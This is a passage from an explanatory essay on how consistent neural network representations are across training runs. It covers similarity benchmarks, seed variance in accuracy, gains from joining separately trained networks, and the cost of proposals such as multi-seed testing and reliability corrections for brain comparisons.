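The benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues can't show which measure best captures internal differences, because several of its tests rely on the networks' behaviour. Networks can be equally accurate but have different representations, as Sevetlidis's bird classifiers did, and a measure that correctly detected such a difference would score worse on the accuracy test. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that networks with identical behaviour could differ internally. Except in the test of layer order, they also compare only the last hidden layer.

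Khandaita and Gerken tried to improve the scores by combining several layers. They turn each layer's similarity matrix into a table of probabilities for stepping from one input to another, where steps between similar inputs are more likely. The product of these tables describes a walk that takes one step in each layer, so two inputs are strongly connected only if several layers link them. They then compare the combined tables of two networks with CKA.

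On BERT's accuracy test, this measure scored 0.43, while the best of the 24 older measures scored 0.35. On the 18-layer image classifier, it scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for ordinary CKA. The best layers also depended on the test. For language models, layers spread through the whole network tracked accuracy best, and the deepest layers tracked individual outputs best. Khandaita and Gerken conclude that neither their measures nor the older ones do well everywhere.

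An evaluator who wants to report consistency has to choose a measure, a layer and a way to prepare the data, and each choice can change the result. Measuring accuracy requires none of these choices once the test set is fixed.

### The case for ignoring internal differences

Most people who use a network need correct answers. If two translation systems return the same sentence for every input, a traveller has no reason to care how either represents grammar. Evaluators serve such users better by spending their budget on more varied test items than by spending it on comparing hidden layers, at least while the test items resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.

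Even the variation in accuracy between runs may matter less than it seems. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To test whether some seeds were really better, he split the 10,000 test images in half. The networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck.

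Jordan explains this by showing that the networks' errors are nearly independent. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. A network that happens to get many of the uncertain images right scores high on that test but has no advantage on new images.

He then estimates how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that misclassify test image $i$, the estimated variance is

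$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test accuracy}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The sum gives the variance that independent errors would produce on $n$ images. The corresponding standard deviation is 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess implies a true standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. Jordan found a similar value for ImageNet.

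This result supports training a standard classifier once if the only goal is to estimate its accuracy. But Jordan studied errors, not representations, and networks of equal quality can still give different answers. He cites earlier findings that two runs disagree on about as many items as each gets wrong, which would be 5% to 6% of the images here. The result may also help explain the low scores on ReSi's accuracy test, since there is little for a measure of representations to predict if accuracy gaps between seeds are mostly luck.

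The result also has exceptions. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, the true standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. Classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects, compared with 0.034 on the original test. The seeds had evidently produced networks that differed in ways the original test hardly revealed. Jordan doesn't know why these differences appear when the images change.

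Variety between training runs can even be useful. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) trained copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet from different random seeds. They joined the copies' last representations end to end, trained a linear classifier on the result, and tested it on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

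| Source of the representation | ImageNet accuracy | iNaturalist accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.58% | 37.91% |
| One wider network with 16 times as many weights | 78.46% | 38.71% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained together as one network | 75.62% | 41.89% |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 78.15% | 46.55% |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 78.36% | 49.65% |

Joining ten copies of a network added about 3 points on ImageNet and almost 12 on iNaturalist. Size doesn't explain the gain, because a single wide network larger than the ten copies combined did little better than one copy on iNaturalist. Training four copies together also helped much less than training them separately.

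Zhang and Bottou give a theoretical reason why the gain is larger on the new task. Suppose two representations each allow a linear classifier to reach the lowest loss that any representation could give on the original task. Joining them can't lower that loss, even if they hold different information. On another task, the classifier may need the information that was redundant before. Real networks only come close to this ideal, so joining their representations can still produce the smaller gain on ImageNet.

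Weight decay raised a single network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but lowered the accuracy of a linear probe on its representation from 49.7% to 29.2% on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. If weight decay also makes runs more alike, as it does in two-layer linear networks, that consistency might come with representations that are less useful for other tasks.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a benefit from combining the outputs of several language model training runs. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit, and changing the data order helped more.

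The gains on iNaturalist show that separately trained networks contain different usable information, but not what that information is or how similar the networks are by the usual measures. Achieving these gains also requires several training runs. A developer who releases one network gives its users only the features it happened to learn, and the network's score doesn't show which useful features are missing.

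### Who needs consistent representations

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, often examine a single released model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) looks for circuits of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, in models such as OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B. As a control, the researchers switched off randomly chosen heads and measured the effect. When they repeated this with eight more random choices per model, the results hardly changed in OLMo, but in Pythia they depended mainly on which heads were chosen. The paper recommends using at least five random seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

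Those seeds determine the choice of attention heads within one trained network. They make the finding about that network more reliable, but only retraining could show whether the same circuit would form again. Individual units may differ between training runs, since few responded consistently across the retrained copies of GPT-2.

Neuroscientists face the problem when they use networks to explain brain activity. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs several times. They identified response patterns that recurred reliably in each person's visual cortex, then measured how well they could recover those patterns from the representations of four image classifiers and from the other people's brain activity.

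In some cases, a trained classifier and an untrained one with random weights predicted brain responses about equally well but recovered different patterns. Someone who saw only the prediction scores might conclude that both networks resembled the brain in the same way. The researchers required the brain patterns to recur across repeated scans, but they used fixed pretrained versions of the trained classifiers, so their results don't show whether a retrained copy would recover the same patterns.

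Engineers need consistency when they store representations and later replace the network that produced them. For example, a search system may store a representation of every document and look for the ones closest to the representation of a query. Suppose the old network places two documents at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new one produces the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees. A query about the first document is now represented as (0, 1), so the system returns the second document. The new network would still do well on any benchmark that used it for both documents and queries.

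McCann documented the same failure in another stored component, a sparse autoencoder, which often failed on a second copy of Pythia until he aligned the two copies with a rotation. The owner of a search system could likewise run a sample of documents through both networks and fit a rotation between the two sets of representations. If the networks differ by more than a rotation, some search results will still change, and the safe solution is to reprocess every document.

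### Proposals and their costs

The most direct proposal is to test each important claim on models trained from several seeds, as Mehrer and colleagues advise for neuroscience. This can require many runs even when the claim concerns only accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights from three seeds. Two runs scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7, a wider spread than any change to the data or training recipe had produced. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each of the two versions compared, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The number of seeds needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect half as large requires about four times as many.

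Researchers can save compute by repeating only the most important configuration. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* did this with three seeds. The gains on two language tests held for every seed, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain. Once the runs exist, comparing their representations takes little extra compute. Five runs give ten pairs, although pairs that share a network aren't independent.

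Some checks avoid retraining the main network. Song and colleagues want researchers to report the consistency of sparse autoencoders, which they can retrain while the language model stays fixed. Raju's geometric stability can be measured on a single network. Neither check shows what the main network would learn if it were trained again.

For comparisons between networks and brains, Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, propose a correction. Brain recordings are noisy, so neuroscientists usually estimate the highest score that any model could reach. Chen and Bonner argue that this limit should also reflect differences between training runs. If $r_{xx}$ is the correlation between runs of the network and $r_{yy}$ is the correlation between repeated brain measurements, the highest correlation to expect between network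 and brain is

$$\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}.$$

Suppose repeated brain measurements correlate with each other at 0.81. A perfectly repeatable network could then reach a correlation of 0.90 with the brain, so a correlation of 0.70 would suggest that the network is missing something. But if the network's own runs correlate at only 0.64, the maximum is 0.72, and 0.70 is close to it. A correlation of 0.30 would still indicate a real mismatch.

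Chen and Bonner tested the formula on simulated data with known similarity, then compared the pattern with real image classifiers and brain scans. Networks and brains were both reliable and fairly similar along the directions of largest variation. Their similarity fell quickly along directions with less variation, even though many of these were still reliable, so noise alone couldn't explain the mismatch.

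The correction requires several trained networks, repeated brain measurements and a way to match the dimensions of one to the other. It also treats differences between seeds as noise, which they may not be. Two modular addition networks that use different frequencies would have a correlation near zero, although each represents its numbers precisely. The formula would then set a very low limit, and a poor match with the brain could seem acceptable. Reporting each run's score alongside the limit would show whether some runs match the brain much better than others.

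Stating which representations are assumed to be equivalent takes almost no work. Klabunde and colleagues found that researchers often choose a similarity measure without much justification, which makes the scores hard to interpret. A useful report would name the layer, the inputs, the number of runs and the changes that the measure ignores, and give the score for untrained copies of the network as a baseline. The main drawback is that stating the equivalence narrows what researchers can claim. For example, agreement up to any linear map may be enough for someone who trains probes, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular unit will appear in the next run.
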